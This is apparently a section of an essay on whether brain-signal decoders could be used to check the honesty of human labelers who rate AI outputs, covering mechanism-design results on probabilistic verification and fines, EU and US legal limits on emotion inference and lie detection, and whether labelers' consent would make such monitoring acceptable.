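Economists have a general theory of checks that sometimes miss a lie. *Mechanism Design* (Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, 2012) shows that if every possible lie has some chance of being caught, large enough payments can make honesty the best choice under any decision rule.

In their model, unlike in brain decoding, only liars are ever caught. If a check catches 20 percent of lies, the necessary fine is 5G, the same as for a decoder with 60 percent accuracy, but honest labelers pay nothing. They give the example of a committee member who votes against views he expressed in a private email and risks embarrassment if the email leaks. Evidence of that kind would be much fairer to labelers than a brain scan, though few labelers will have left any.

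Catching only large lies may achieve nothing. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which rules out strategyproof elections with three or more possible winners, still holds if voters can lie only by swapping two neighboring options in their ranking. A decoder that detected when someone praised an answer they hated, but missed smaller distortions, would still leave room for strategic lying.

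With larger fines, the developer can check fewer labels. Krajbich's thesis suggests scanning a random sample of people and raising the fines in proportion. If the developer scanned 5 percent of labels at 60 percent accuracy, the fine in the $25 example would rise from $125 to $2,500. Honest labelers would still lose $50 per label on average, but they would now face a 2 percent chance of losing $2,500 on each label.

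In *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, Ferraioli and Ventre (2018) doubt that anyone could enforce the fines needed to keep checks rare. They study a stricter standard, under which honesty must be the best choice even for people who cannot reason through what others might do. They prove that if some participants cannot be checked at all, then for some decisions the number of checks must grow in proportion to the size of the group.

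The size of a fine has practical limits too. If a labeler earns $5 per label and can lose no more than that, a decoder with 60 percent accuracy deters only lies worth up to $1 to the labeler. At 56 percent accuracy, the limit falls to 60 cents.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, consider people who can fail a test on purpose without the examiner knowing. For example, a good pianist can imitate a bad one, but not vice versa. The designer can therefore reserve a reward for people who are able to pass, but not for people who are unable to.

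Many brain responses are easier to suppress than to fake. If a labeler reports a mistake and shows the usual brain response to errors, that response gives the complaint some support. A labeler who reports no mistake and shows no response may just have been thinking about something else. Checking reports against an error signal could therefore discourage false complaints more than false approval, but it would stop deterring false complaints if labelers learned to imitate the response.

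Ball and Kattwinkel also examine a seller who checks whether buyers qualify for a discount and refuses to sell to those who fail. As the checks improve, the most the seller can earn rises smoothly from its level with no checks to its level with perfect ones. In Krajbich's theorem, by contrast, a barely informative signal is enough to produce full honesty because fines can be unlimited. If fines are limited, a weak decoder will probably help only a little.

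### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025 and has no exception for consent. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the Act's preamble, disgust and satisfaction are emotions but pain and fatigue are not, so a decoder that detects whether a labeler likes an answer would probably be illegal, while one that detects tiredness would not. It is less clear whether noticing a mistake counts as an emotion. Under the European Commission's guidelines, "workplace" includes remote and self-employed work, so hiring labelers as contractors would probably not avoid the ban. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

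In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test. Its definition of a lie detector covers polygraphs and similar devices used to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual". A scheme that fines people when their brain responses conflict with their reports comes much closer to that definition than one that uses brain responses only as a reward.

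Employees generally cannot waive their rights under the Act by contract. The Act exempts government employers, some security and drug companies, and polygraph tests in investigations of specific losses, but none of these exemptions obviously covers data labeling. It is uncertain whether the Act covers many labelers, because it protects employees and job applicants, and many labelers are independent contractors.

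Several US states, including Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut, have also passed laws on neural data, but these regulate its use instead of banning it. Colorado's law, in force since August 2024, requires companies to get consent before processing this data, but does not protect people acting as workers. California's law, in force since January 2025, covers workers at the larger businesses subject to the state's privacy law and gives them the right to be notified and to limit some uses. Its definition of neural data includes activity in the nerves outside the brain but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it is debatable whether sweat and pupil readings count.

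### Would consent make it acceptable?

Supporters of such monitoring could argue that a few labelers may influence what a model tells millions of people, who never agreed to that influence. Athletes accept drug tests to keep competition fair. A developer could likewise invite well-paid volunteers to wear sensors while they judge the most sensitive material, and let them return to ordinary work at any time. It could delete the recordings after each session and have a person review the case before it imposes any penalty.

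Consent is weaker when a person needs the job. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually consent freely to an employer's use of their data, because refusing may have consequences. Recordings can also reveal more than the labeler agreed to share, such as their reaction to a political or religious statement. Consent also doesn't make a high rate of false accusations acceptable. Few people would defend a drug test that wrongly accused 40 percent of clean athletes, even if the athletes took it willingly.

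Accuracy matters more to this dispute than consent. If a decoder were right 99 percent of the time and hard to fool, the fine would only need to be slightly more than the labeler's gain from lying, and honest labelers would lose an average of about 1 percent of that amount per label. A volunteer could reasonably accept those terms, but no decoder is nearly that accurate for opinions.

With today's decoders, asking for volunteers could make steering worse. People the decoder often misreads would lose money and leave. Those who had learned to control their readings would gain the most by staying.
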